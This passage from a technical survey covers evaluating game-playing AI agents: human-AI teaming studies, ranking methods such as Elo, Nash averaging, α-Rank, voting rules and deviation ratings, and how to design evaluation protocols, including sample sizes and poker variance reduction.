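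People do much better with one another. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17 points, while the best rule-based programs averaged 15 with human partners. The 17-point average may be too high, since *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that people playing online often abandon games once a perfect score is out of reach.

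*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a learned agent would make a better partner for people than a hand-written one. The learned agent was trained with Other-Play, a method meant to prevent private codes. The hand-written agent, SmartBot, follows fixed rules. Each person played a series of games with each partner without knowing which was which, then rated them both. The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher and be more popular.

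Team scores with SmartBot and with the learned agent showed no statistically significant difference, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, says that people found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two agents were equally good, but the result shows that people can clearly prefer one agent even when the scores don't show which is better. The study compared only two agents, so it can't show that people dislike learned partners in general.

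*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a follow-up with 241 people, looked for measures that predict these preferences. The team's score predicted them less well than several measures that require no human participants, including how varied an agent's actions are and how well it plays with other programs. A laboratory could use such measures to discard unpromising agents before recruiting anyone. But the human trials covered only a selection of agents, one of which played at random, and a few extreme agents can strongly affect correlations like these.

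Both partners in Siu and colleagues' study were AI agents, so the ratings have no human baseline. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a study with that baseline, in which each of 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one.

OpenAI Five trained only with copies of itself, but it also played alongside people in over 35,000 games during the public event. OpenAI (2019) says its testers felt supported and had fun. This is encouraging, but it is closer to a testimonial than a measurement because there was no other partner for comparison.

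### Melting Pot and Concordia

Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error, varies the partners more systematically. It separates the rules of a game from the other players, so a tester can put the same agent into many combinations of the two. The Concordia contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference applied the idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of situation, such as haggling over fruit, deciding whether to join a strike, and agreeing on a pub with friends.

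Each agent played both as a **resident**, controlling most of the characters while the organisers' own agents controlled the rest, and as a **visitor**, controlling only a minority. An agent that always insists on the same pub would do well as a resident, because its copies would all agree, but badly as a visitor among friends who prefer another.

The 25 teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked their agents on 14 that the teams had not seen. All the agents used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Agents scored lower in scenarios that called for persuasion or for discouraging antisocial behaviour.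 The top three agents were the same under Elo and several voting methods.

The highest possible score may be out of reach with a stubborn partner, so an average of 0.426 doesn't mean the agents missed more than half of what they could have achieved. The average is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. The more lasting result may be that several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that these teams had overfitted their agents to the public scenarios.

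### Who needs which measure

A game designer may not want the strongest agent. The monster that hunts the player in *Alien: Isolation* is central to the game's success, according to *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (2020), a study based on interviews with 17 people who make game agents. If the monster caught every player immediately, it would have a perfect win rate but ruin the game.

*Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) draws on four projects at Electronic Arts to argue for judging agents by both skill and style, with the right target for each depending on the job. Some of the agents tested games before release, and others were meant to play like people. A designer checking whether a player could rush through a game in a day needs an agent that takes the fastest route, while a designer estimating how long most customers will take needs one that wanders and makes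 mistakes as they do. For a computer-controlled teammate, players' ratings matter more than skill or style, since Siu and colleagues could not have told from their scores which partner people wanted.

The organiser of a competition between people and programs needs a result that both sides accept as fair. Limits on speed and information matter most, and the organiser should set them for short bursts as well as on average. The organiser must also decide whether the human players may study the agent beforehand. If they may not, the agent has an advantage that a famous human player would not, because opponents can study a famous player's old games.

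The right test depends on what a researcher wants to claim. A few dozen anonymous games are enough to place an agent roughly among human players. To show that people can't learn to beat it, researchers need to freeze the agent, let anyone play it, reward repeated wins and report the results for each team. To show that it cooperates well, they need to test it with partners its developers have never seen, and some of those partners should be people.

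## Ranking agents when results form cycles

No order from best to worst fits a cycle, so a ranking has to include a tie or contradict one of the results. Methods also differ in how much their rankings depend on which agents are in the pool.

### What to ask of a ranking

Balduzzi and colleagues want a ranking method to be unaffected by added copies of an agent (clone invariance), to be stable when the data change slightly, and to give the expected ranking in simple cases. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) add that the method should work for any number of players.

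- **Clone invariance:** adding a copy of an agent leaves the ratings of the others unchanged.
- **Stability:** a small change in the results changes the ratings only slightly.
- **Agreement with plain cases:** an agent that beats every other comes first, and agents in a perfectly even cycle tie.
- **Use with many players:** the method also covers games with three or more players and games that are not zero-sum.

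Of these, Elo fully satisfies only stability. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows how adding copies of an agent distorts Elo ratings. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three agents give A a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B in the pool, that chance falls to about 63%, even though no agent plays differently.

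Elo can also fail to rank an agent first when it beats all the others. In another of their examples, three agents compete in five events, and the rankings below reproduce the result.

| Event | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |

C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three. But A finishes ahead of B in four, so A and C each win six of their ten comparisons, and Elo rates them equal.

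The usual way to apply Elo to games with many players is to split each game into pairs of players. Elo then treats a seven-player game as 21 separate two-player matches.

### Nash averaging

A plain average counts every opponent equally. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives more weight to the opponents that a clever rival would choose. It has four steps:

1. Convert each win rate to log-odds, *L<sub>ij</sub>*.
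2. Treat the table as a game in which two players each pick an agent, and the payoff is the log-odds of one agent beating the other.
3. Find the equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly.
4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against opponents drawn from that equilibrium.

If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the equilibrium probability of agent *j*, the rating is

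$$n_i = \sum_j p_j L_{ij}$$

In one example, agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time (log-odds of 4.6). The table shows the effect of adding a copy of C.

| Agent | Plain average before | Plain average after | Equilibrium probability after | Nash average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of C | – | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

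Adding a second copy of C gives B two opponents it beats and A two it loses to, so B's plain average rises and A's falls. In the equilibrium, the two copies split the one-third probability that C had before, and the Nash averages stay at zero.

Nash averaging also corrects Elo's error in the transitive example, where A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. Elo puts B first, but Nash averaging puts A first because the equilibrium uses only A. B and C then tie at −0.20, because the method counts only their results against A and ignores B's 95% win rate against C.

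The ratings can also be unstable. Balduzzi and colleagues' second example combines a cycle with a clear order, where ε is the weight on the clear order. The log-odds are 1 + ε for A against B, 1 + ε for B against C, and 1 − 2ε for C against A. The equilibrium is

$$p = \begin{cases} \left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{3}, \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{3}, \frac{1+\varepsilon}{3}\right) & \text{if } \varepsilon \le \frac12 \\ (1, 0, 0) & \text{if } \varepsilon > \frac12 \end{cases}$$

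The next table compares the results just below and just above the jump at ½.

| ε | C's win rate against A | Equilibrium (A, B, C) | Nash averages (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 50.5% | 49.7%, 0.7%, 49.7% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51 | 49.5% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |

B drops from a tie for first to a distant last because the win rate between A and C changes by one percentage point. B's own results are nearly the same in both rows, where it loses to A and beats C about 82% of the time. Even 2,500 games between A and C would leave a standard error of one point, so an evaluator could easily rank B incorrectly.

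Balduzzi and colleagues do prove a weaker kind of stability. An equilibrium computed from a slightly inaccurate table is still nearly unbeatable in the accurate table. The method is therefore more trustworthy for choosing a mixture of agents to enter in a contest than for ranking the agents outside that mixture.

### α-Rank

In 2019, Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed α-Rank, which is based on models of evolution. A whole population uses one agent until a randomly chosen challenger appears and either dies out or takes over. A challenger is more likely to take over if it does better against the current agent, and the number α sets how strongly results affect that chance. An agent's score is the share of time the population uses it in the long run.

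If α is very large, a challenger takes over when it is the favourite and almost never otherwise. In the cycle of A, B and C, the population moves from C to B to A and back to C, spending a third of its time on each.

With a copy of C in the pool, each step picks one of three challengers. A now loses its place two thirds of the time, because either copy of C can replace it. B and the copies of C each lose their place to a stronger agent only one third of the time. The long-run shares become 1/5 for A, 2/5 for B and 1/5 for each copy of C. α-Rank therefore raises B and lowers A, just as the plain average did.

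α-Rank has the advantage of extending to any number of players. The population then has one agent in each position of the game, and the agent in only one position changes at a time. But the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 100 million when any of ten agents can fill each of eight positions.

### Games as votes

Lanctot and colleagues treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents. The method uses only these rankings, so it doesn't have to compare chips in poker with goals in football.

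A Condorcet winner is an agent that wins more comparisons than it loses against each of the others. C is the Condorcet winner of the five events above. There may be no Condorcet winner, even if every individual ranking is clear. If three maps rank the agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two maps to one.

Voting methods differ in how they handle cycles and in what other properties they guarantee. One such property is population consistency, which requires that if two separate sets of games produce the same winner, combining the sets does not change the winner.

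| Method | How it works | Picks a Condorcet winner | Resists copies | Population consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | A point for every agent ranked below | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | A point for every opponent beaten overall, half for a tie | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Finds an equilibrium with vote margins as payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

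No deterministic method can be population-consistent and also always pick a Condorcet winner when one exists. Maximal lotteries do both by returning probabilities instead of a single winner. These probabilities are an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in which the payoff for *x* against *y* is the number of votes that rank *x* above *y* minus the number that rank *y* above *x*. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the agents with positive probability and repeat the process on the rest, much as Nash clustering does.

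Researchers tested how well several ranking methods predict results in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, using 31,049 online games between 52,958 people, or about four games per person. In each of 50 random splits, they ranked the players using 28,049 games and counted how many pairs finished in the opposite order in the other 3,000. The Copeland voting method made the fewest errors. Approval voting, which counts how often a player finishes in the top two or three, also did better than Elo. But Borda, another voting method, did worse than Elo, so treating games as votes doesn't guarantee better predictions.

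Soft Condorcet Optimization, a later method, gives every agent a rating θ and looks for the ratings that contradict the fewest votes. It minimises

$$\sum_{\text{votes } a \succ b} \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_b - \theta_a}{\tau}\right)$$

where each vote puts *a* above *b*, σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and τ is a chosen scale. When the ratings are far apart compared with τ, a vote that they contradict costs about 1 and any other costs about 0. In the example with win rates of 55%, 95% and 55%, the order A, B, C contradicts an average of 0.95 results in every three matches, while Elo's order of B, A, C contradicts 1.05.

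*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* used this method together with α-Rank in 2026. It compared search programs written with help from language models against 15 established ones, across more than 400 games. The paper's stated reasons for not using Elo were that the games score results on different scales and that results can form cycles. One of the new programs ranked first in all four groups of tests.

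### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging does not extend easily beyond two-player zero-sum games. Other games can have several equilibria that lead to different ratings, and finding even one can take too much computation.

Marris and colleagues therefore use a coarse correlated equilibrium. An imaginary referee draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a known probability distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would do better on average by always making one fixed choice instead. If σ(*a*) is the probability of combination *a*, and *G<sub>p</sub>* is player *p*'s payoff, the rating of choice *a*′ is the average gain from switching to it:

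$$r_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big]$$

At an equilibrium, this is never above zero. Many distributions can qualify, so the method selects the ratings as follows:

1. Find a distribution that makes the largest gain from switching as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the choices that stand in the way of lowering it further.
3. Repeat for the remaining choices until all of them have a rating.

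Each round is a linear program, and every round fixes at least one rating.

The proof of clone invariance is short. A copy of a choice offers exactly the same gain from switching as the original, so it adds no new restriction on the referee. The referee can now divide probability between the original and the copy, but this does not change which gains are possible. Since the method selects the gains and not the probabilities, the ratings stay the same.

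*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) explains that selecting the most evenly spread equilibrium would not work here because copying a choice increases its total share. An even spread over A and B gives each one half, but with three copies of B, it gives B three quarters in total. The paper proposes a modified measure of spread that treats similar choices as partial copies, which also helps with near-duplicates. The user has to decide how similar two choices must be to count as copies.

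Marris and colleagues illustrate deviation ratings with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 points if they make the same choice. A win is worth 4 points for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors. When strategies are ranked by their average payoff against all opponents, rock comes first, and the equilibrium mixture, included as a fourth strategy, comes third. Adding many strategies that mostly play paper moves scissors to first place. In both cases, all the strategies have equal deviation ratings.

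Another experiment tested whether the ratings help improve a population. It started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, both plain averages and deviation ratings brought the population closer to an equilibrium of the full game. In a game that was not zero-sum, only deviation ratings did. But neither method raised the policies' average payoff.

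In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings match Nash averages apart from a constant and the choice between tied equilibria. They therefore jump in the same way when ε passes ½, so a rating can be clone-invariant for many players and still be unstable.

### One cycle, several rankings

The three Go programs that form a cycle show how much the choice of method matters. The value-network version of AlphaGo beats the policy-network version, which beats Zen, which beats the value-network version. The table shows what each method produces from their results, again using 99% as the policy-network version's win rate against Zen.

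| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average log-odds | Policy net, value net, Zen |
| Nash averaging and deviation ratings | Three-way tie |
| α-Rank with a very large α | Three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery, in order of probability | Value net 62%, Zen 25%, policy net 13% |
| Fewest contradicted results | Value net, policy net, Zen |

The last method keeps the two results with the largest margins and contradicts only Zen's 60% win rate against the value net. Its ranking is the easiest to defend if the evaluator has to name a single order. A tie describes the cycle more accurately but doesn't help anyone choose a program.

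The lottery probabilities describe how to mix the agents so that no opponent has an advantage, not how strong each agent is. In a three-way cycle, each agent's probability is proportional to the margin in the match between the other two, so the policy net's near-perfect record against Zen increases the value net's share rather than the policy net's. Lanctot and colleagues nevertheless use these probabilities to order agents within a group.

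### When an equilibrium ignores most of the data

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. In this method, one player chooses an agent and the other chooses the games that are hardest for it. The human baseline tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had not yet surpassed people, and that the collection was weighted towards games that suited programs.

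The tie dates from 2018, and two years later DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard collection. The tie was also less informative than it sounds, because all agents given positive weight in an equilibrium have the same rating by construction.

Lanctot and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight programs and found that the equilibrium gave weight to only four of the 54 games. Four programs tied for first. When they added the human baseline and a random player, three of the four games changed, and *Montezuma's Revenge* went from no weight to 40%. By contrast, all nine voting methods they tried ranked Rainbow first, and it was also the Condorcet winner.

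A similar problem occurred with language models on eight tasks. GPT-4 came first on seven, but the equilibrium put 86.5% of its weight on the other one, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5.

Choosing the hardest games makes sense if an opponent or a customer can choose them too, for the same reason that exploitability is worth measuring. It makes less sense for measuring how agents do across a typical collection of games. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes control away from the user and call it "a harsh master". They recommend it mainly for diverse sets of agents and games, where ignoring duplicates is most useful.

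### Should copies count?

Lanctot and colleagues also object to clone invariance for tasks. An evaluator who thinks one game is twice as important as another may want to count it twice, which a method that ignores copies prevents. They therefore require only that copies of *agents* make no difference, and leave the weights on games to the evaluator.

The same objection can apply to agents. Suppose half the opponents on a game server play like C in the three-way cycle. B will win more games there than A, and a plain average correctly reflects this. A clone-invariant rating, by design, ignores how common each kind of opponent is. This helps when the pool contains whatever agents a laboratory happened to train, but hurts when the pool is a fair sample of the opponents an agent will meet.

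Ratings can also influence what developers build. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues repeatedly added whichever language model would get the highest rating. With Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skills that the test questions covered most often, while with clone-invariant ratings they kept a wider range of skills. The simulation assumes that developers care only about the rating, so it shows how ratings push developers more than what they are likely to build.

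### Missing matches and cost

Equilibrium methods for several players need a result for every combination of agents, which for the Diplomacy data means a table of more than 10<sup>33</sup> entries. Maximal lotteries need results only for pairs of agents, but that table would still have 2.8 billion entries (the paper gives 2.8 million, evidently a slip). Pools of AI agents are usually far smaller, so table size becomes a serious problem mainly when many agents can fill many positions.

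Missing results matter even in small pools of agents. Marris and colleagues wanted to rate language models with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. But each question on the site had answers from only two models, so they used another dataset.

Vote margins don't require a complete table, but a pair that never met counts as a tie. They also give more weight to pairs that met often. An agent that wins 520 of 1,000 games has a margin of 40, while one that wins 18 of 20 has a margin of 16. An evaluator can avoid the uneven weighting by scheduling the same number of games for every pair or by using win rates instead of counts.

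### Rankings for each context, and rankings without scores

Some apparent cycles come from combining results from different conditions, as in the example with three maps. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a question, a task or a group of users, instead of one for the whole dataset.

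Most pairs of agents have no recorded comparison in a given context, so the NashEval method first predicts the missing results. It corrects the predictions using the comparisons people did make, giving more weight to kinds of comparison that were unlikely to appear in the data. It then trains a model to output, for each context, a mixture of agents that is as hard to beat as possible.

They tested this on ten language models with 8,742 questions and on five driving agents in 256 settings. Three judges supplied the preferences in each test. The table gives exploitability, which here means the average margin by which judges would prefer the best rival choice of agent in each context.

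| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| NashEval without the correction | 0.398 | 0.068 |
| Bradley-Terry for each context, with a correction | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

The benefit is clearer for the driving agents than for the language models, where even the best method remains far from unbeatable. Ma and colleagues say NashEval won every direct comparison, but in their own results uncorrected Bradley-Terry has a slight advantage over it on the language models. The agents did not play against one another in either test, so it is not yet clear how well this would work for games, where a context could be a map or a set of rules.

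In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) define an equilibrium for cases where scores can't be compared. Each player ranks their own options, rather than scoring them, for every choice the others could make. A voting rule then combines these rankings to find the best response.

Suppose an opponent plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. Against rock, the player's moves rank paper, rock, scissors from best to worst, and this ranking gets 25% of the votes. The rankings against paper and scissors get 30% and 45%. If first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, rock averages 1.15 points, scissors 1.05 and paper 0.80, so rock is the best response. Average payoffs, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, give the same answer.

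When applied to the results of the eight Atari programs, the method gave each program one of four grades on every game. Rainbow ranked first even when an adversary could choose the games, whereas Nash averaging had left it in a four-way tie. This is partly because grades hide the size of a lead, so an adversary gains less from a game on which Rainbow does unusually badly. However, some voting rules turn a zero-sum game into one whose equilibrium is much harder to compute, so the method loses a practical advantage of Nash averaging.

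### Rating language models by role in Werewolf

Game Arena uses an equilibrium method to rate language models at Werewolf. Each game has two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role every night, and a Doctor who can protect one player. A model's overall win rate depends partly on which side it plays on. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model play all eight seats in 500 games, and the villagers' side won 56.7%.

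To separate skill from the luck of the draw, they compute every model's win rate in each role and set up an imaginary game with three players:

1. One player picks a role, and the other two each pick a model.
2. The model players compete for the higher win rate in that role.
3. The role player scores the size of the difference, and so prefers roles that separate the models.
4. An equilibrium of this game gives a distribution over pairs of models and roles.
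5. A model's rating is its average result against opponents and roles drawn from that distribution.

With eight models and four roles, this method needs only 32 win rates, far fewer than a full eight-player analysis requires. Because it averages over teammates, it cannot show which models work well together.

The next table compares these ratings with Elo ratings computed from pairs of models. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

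| Model | Role-based rating | Range | Elo | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +0.10% | −0.01 to +0.21 | 151 | 144–160 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67 to −0.05 | 124 | 116–132 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72 to −0.52 | 122 | 115–130 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98 to −0.64 | 110 | 103–119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33 to −3.01 | 96 | 89–105 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05 to −4.41 | 50 | 43–59 |
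| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17 to −4.39 | 39 | 33–48 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93 to −5.63 | 0 | – |

The order is the same, as it is under a team version of Elo and under OpenSkill, a rating system designed for team games. We should expect this because the full set of Werewolf games contained no cycle, so the comparison does not test how the methods handle one.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues prefer the role-based ratings because these have tighter confidence intervals than team Elo and OpenSkill. Compared with pairwise Elo, the role-based ratings separate Claude Opus from Claude Sonnet more clearly but the two Gemini models less clearly.

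The breakdown by role is more useful than the overall order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both did worse as the Seer, which suggests they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

The method also adjusts for uncertainty. Instead of the difference between two win rates, it uses the chance that one would come out higher if both varied at random. According to the appendix, they vary as much as the result of a single game does, so a model with a 60% win rate has only about a 56% chance of coming out above one with 50%. Because this variation does not shrink as the models play more games, the adjustment compresses all the differences but doesn't reduce the influence of roles with less data, such as the Seer, which each model played about 3,900 times, compared with 15,700 for the villager.

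The ratings also may not be clone invariant. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues choose the most evenly spread equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues warn that this choice is sensitive to copies unless the measure of spread accounts for them. If Game Arena uses the ordinary measure, entering several near-identical versions of one model could change the ratings of the others.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried ranking the 28 possible pairs of models as teams. One pair beat another if both its members won and both members of the other pair lost. The results were inconclusive, with a three-way tie for first under Copeland. They point out that 368 of the 756 entries in the table were empty, which may have contributed. But more games could have filled only 32 of those entries, because in the other 336 the two pairs share a model and so cannot be on opposite sides.

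A different calculation gave clearer results. It measured how a team's win rate changed when one model replaced another in the same role, averaged over the teams in which the original model had played. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised the average win rate in every role, while the effect of substituting Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and the model it replaced.

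## Designing an evaluation protocol with several measures

An evaluation protocol specifies which opponents an agent plays, under what conditions and how many times, and what the evaluator publishes. Ranking methods are applied to the results afterward. No standard protocol covers strength, worst-case performance, robustness and playing style together.

### Why a standard is hard to agree on

The argument that no protocol can be neutral has five premises:

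1. An agent's results depend on its opponents.
2. The rules of a game define which policies are legal, but not which ones to test against.
3. In large games, evaluators can only bound an agent's worst case.
4. Different measures can rank the same agents differently.
5. A combined score needs weights, and no amount of game data determines them.

All five are true, but they rule out less than they seem to.

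A result is relative to the opponents used, but anyone can repeat the test if evaluators publish those opponents and keep them fixed. A fixed set becomes less useful over time, however. Developers can tune their agents to it, and once agents beat every opponent in the set, their scores no longer distinguish them.

Evaluators still have to choose the set of opponents. The game's rules define one candidate, the set of all legal policies, which is the set used to compute exploitability. For an average result, evaluators have to choose opponents based on the agent's intended use. A games company might sample the players on its server, while a competition organiser might want the strongest programs available. These differences make it hard to set one standard for everybody, but each use can still have its own.

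In small games, evaluators can compute the worst case exactly. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) reports exact exploitability at every training checkpoint in four such games, including Leduc poker and Goofspiel. For larger games, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends attacking every agent with the same learning algorithm in the same configuration, and warns that the algorithm's own ability limits the result. Using the same attacker makes the figures comparable, but it may suit one agent better than another. The attacks on AlphaZero also showed that a better training method can raise an attacker's win rate severalfold. This is the most serious of the five problems, because evaluators can agree on an attacker without knowing how far its result is from the true worst case.

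Several measures are useful because they can disagree, and disagreement is a problem only for someone who needs a single ranking. Rubin's card-game agents, for example, were almost even in direct play, but their results differed more against trained attackers.

An evaluator can sometimes derive the measures' weights from the expected opponents, as in the repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark. Otherwise, the evaluator can report the range of weights for which one agent stays ahead. Weights are unnecessary if one agent is better on every measure, but this becomes rarer as measures are added. If the measures are independent and two agents are equally likely to lead on each, the chance that one of them leads on every measure is 1/2 with two measures and 1/16 with five.

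So the argument rules out a single neutral score, but not a standard list of things to publish, which would leave readers to apply their own weights.

### Opponents, seats and conditions

The simplest design uses one opponent. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) grades every agent by its win rate against one fixed expert program. This works well during development, when researchers want to see the effect of changing one design choice at a time. But testing against one opponent can't reveal a cycle, in which agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and an agent can score well by exploiting that opponent's mistakes.

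In a round robin, every agent plays every other. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), about an agent for a card game, combines this with fixed opponents. Its 20 finalists play one another, and each also plays a random player and a rule-based program. Later researchers can use these two players as reference points. The drawback of a round robin is the number of matches, since 20 agents make 190 pairs and 39 make 741. With fixed opponents, the number of matches grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

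Seats matter even between well-matched agents. Rubin's search agent won 54% to 56% of its games against the champion program when it went first, but 46.6% when it went second. An evaluator who always gave it the same seat could have reported either program as the stronger one, depending on the seat. Evaluators can avoid this by having each agent play each seat equally often.

Alternating who moves first does not show which player is better if turn order decides the game. In Connect Four, the first player can always win with perfect play, so two perfect players would split their games evenly. Two imperfect players that had both memorised the winning line would do the same. Starting from varied positions, as Game Arena did with its 20 chess openings, makes such a tie less likely.

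Conditions also include the harness, the software that describes the game to a language model and reads its moves, because a rating depends on both the model and the harness. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) re-entered eight models on the Game Arena platform with an updated harness. The eight models' ratings rose by 21 to 101 Elo points, while the ratings of 15 unchanged models changed by −27 to +19 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, going from 46 to 147.

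### How many matches

Suppose A's true win rate against B is 52% and there are no draws. After *n* games, the standard error of the measured win rate is about 0.5/√*n*, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. The interval is 2 percentage points wide on each side when

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.02, \qquad n = 2{,}401$$

This is too few games. Half the time, the measured win rate will come out below 52%, and the interval will then include 50%. To detect the difference in 80% of experiments, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors above 50%, or 2.8 in total:

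$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.5}{0.02}\right)^2 = 4{,}900$$

| True win rate | Games needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving an agent's advantage quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. Draws reduce that number. If half the games are draws, detecting the same average score takes half as many games as would be needed without draws.

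Indirect comparisons require more games. If A and B play a common opponent instead of each other, and their win rates are 52% and 50%, both figures contain noise, so each agent needs about 9,800 games, or 19,600 in total. Using a fixed set of opponents reduces the number of games needed to rank many agents roughly, but not the number needed to separate two close ones.

Published tests often use fewer games. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* uses 2,000 for its main agents and 400 to 600 for broad comparisons, which it describes as enough to rank regimes but not neighbours in the ranking. *Alpha-Kitten* also uses 2,000 for each pair of finalists, in an evaluation of 1,326,300 games. It uses only 200 for each pair that includes a language model, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

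Rubin chose the number of games before starting. The agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.37% to 52.33%. With the same percentage after 1,000 games, the interval would have run from about 48% to 54%. Choosing the number in advance also avoids the extra false positives caused by stopping early. An evaluator who checks the results ten times and stops as soon as they look significant will declare two equal agents different about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

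These formulas assume that games are independent, which is rarely true of games against people. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports a 20-game match between Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos scored 85%, counting draws as half. The match took three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare new tactics. Because he kept adapting, an ordinary confidence interval does not strictly apply.

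### Removing luck from the results

Poker needs even more games because the size of a win varies so much. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of 25.96 chips per hand in two-player no-limit hold'em with a big blind of 2 chips. With that much variation, an evaluator would need about 259,000 hands to estimate a player's winnings to within 5 big blinds per 100 hands. In a 2015 match, four professionals beat the program Claudico by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

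Duplicate deals remove some of this luck. Game Arena shuffles the decks in advance and plays each 100-hand sequence twice, with the two models swapping seats and cards the second time. If the two results each have a standard deviation of σ and their correlation is *r*, their average has a variance of σ²(1 + *r*)/2. Swapping makes *r* negative because the cards that helped a model the first time help its opponent the second time, so the average varies less than it would over two independent deals.

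The luck doesn't cancel completely, because two models play the same cards differently. Plomecka and colleagues found that taking the pairing into account made their confidence intervals for poker 10% narrower, which is worth about a fifth of the games. (They counted who won each session, not chips, so the gain in chips may be different.)

AIVAT removes much more luck by correcting each result for what could have happened. It works as follows:

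1. Before the match, choose a value function, which estimates how much each situation is worth to the agent.
2. For each random event with known probabilities, take the average value of all the possible outcomes and subtract the value of the one that occurred.
3. Add these corrections to the actual result.

Suppose a card is equally likely to be good or bad for the agent, and the value function values these outcomes at +10 and −10 chips, for an average of 0. If the agent gets the good card and wins 12, the correction is 0 − 10, and the corrected result is +2. If it gets the bad card and loses 9, the correction is 0 + 10, and the corrected result is +1. The correction reduces the difference between the two results from 21 chips to 1.

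The corrections average zero over all possible outcomes, so a poor value function removes less luck but does not favour either player. AIVAT corrects for the agent's own random choices as it does for the cards, and also averages over all the private cards the agent could have held. This reduced the standard deviation from 25.96 to 8.10 chips, which cuts the number of hands needed in the example from 259,000 to about 25,000.

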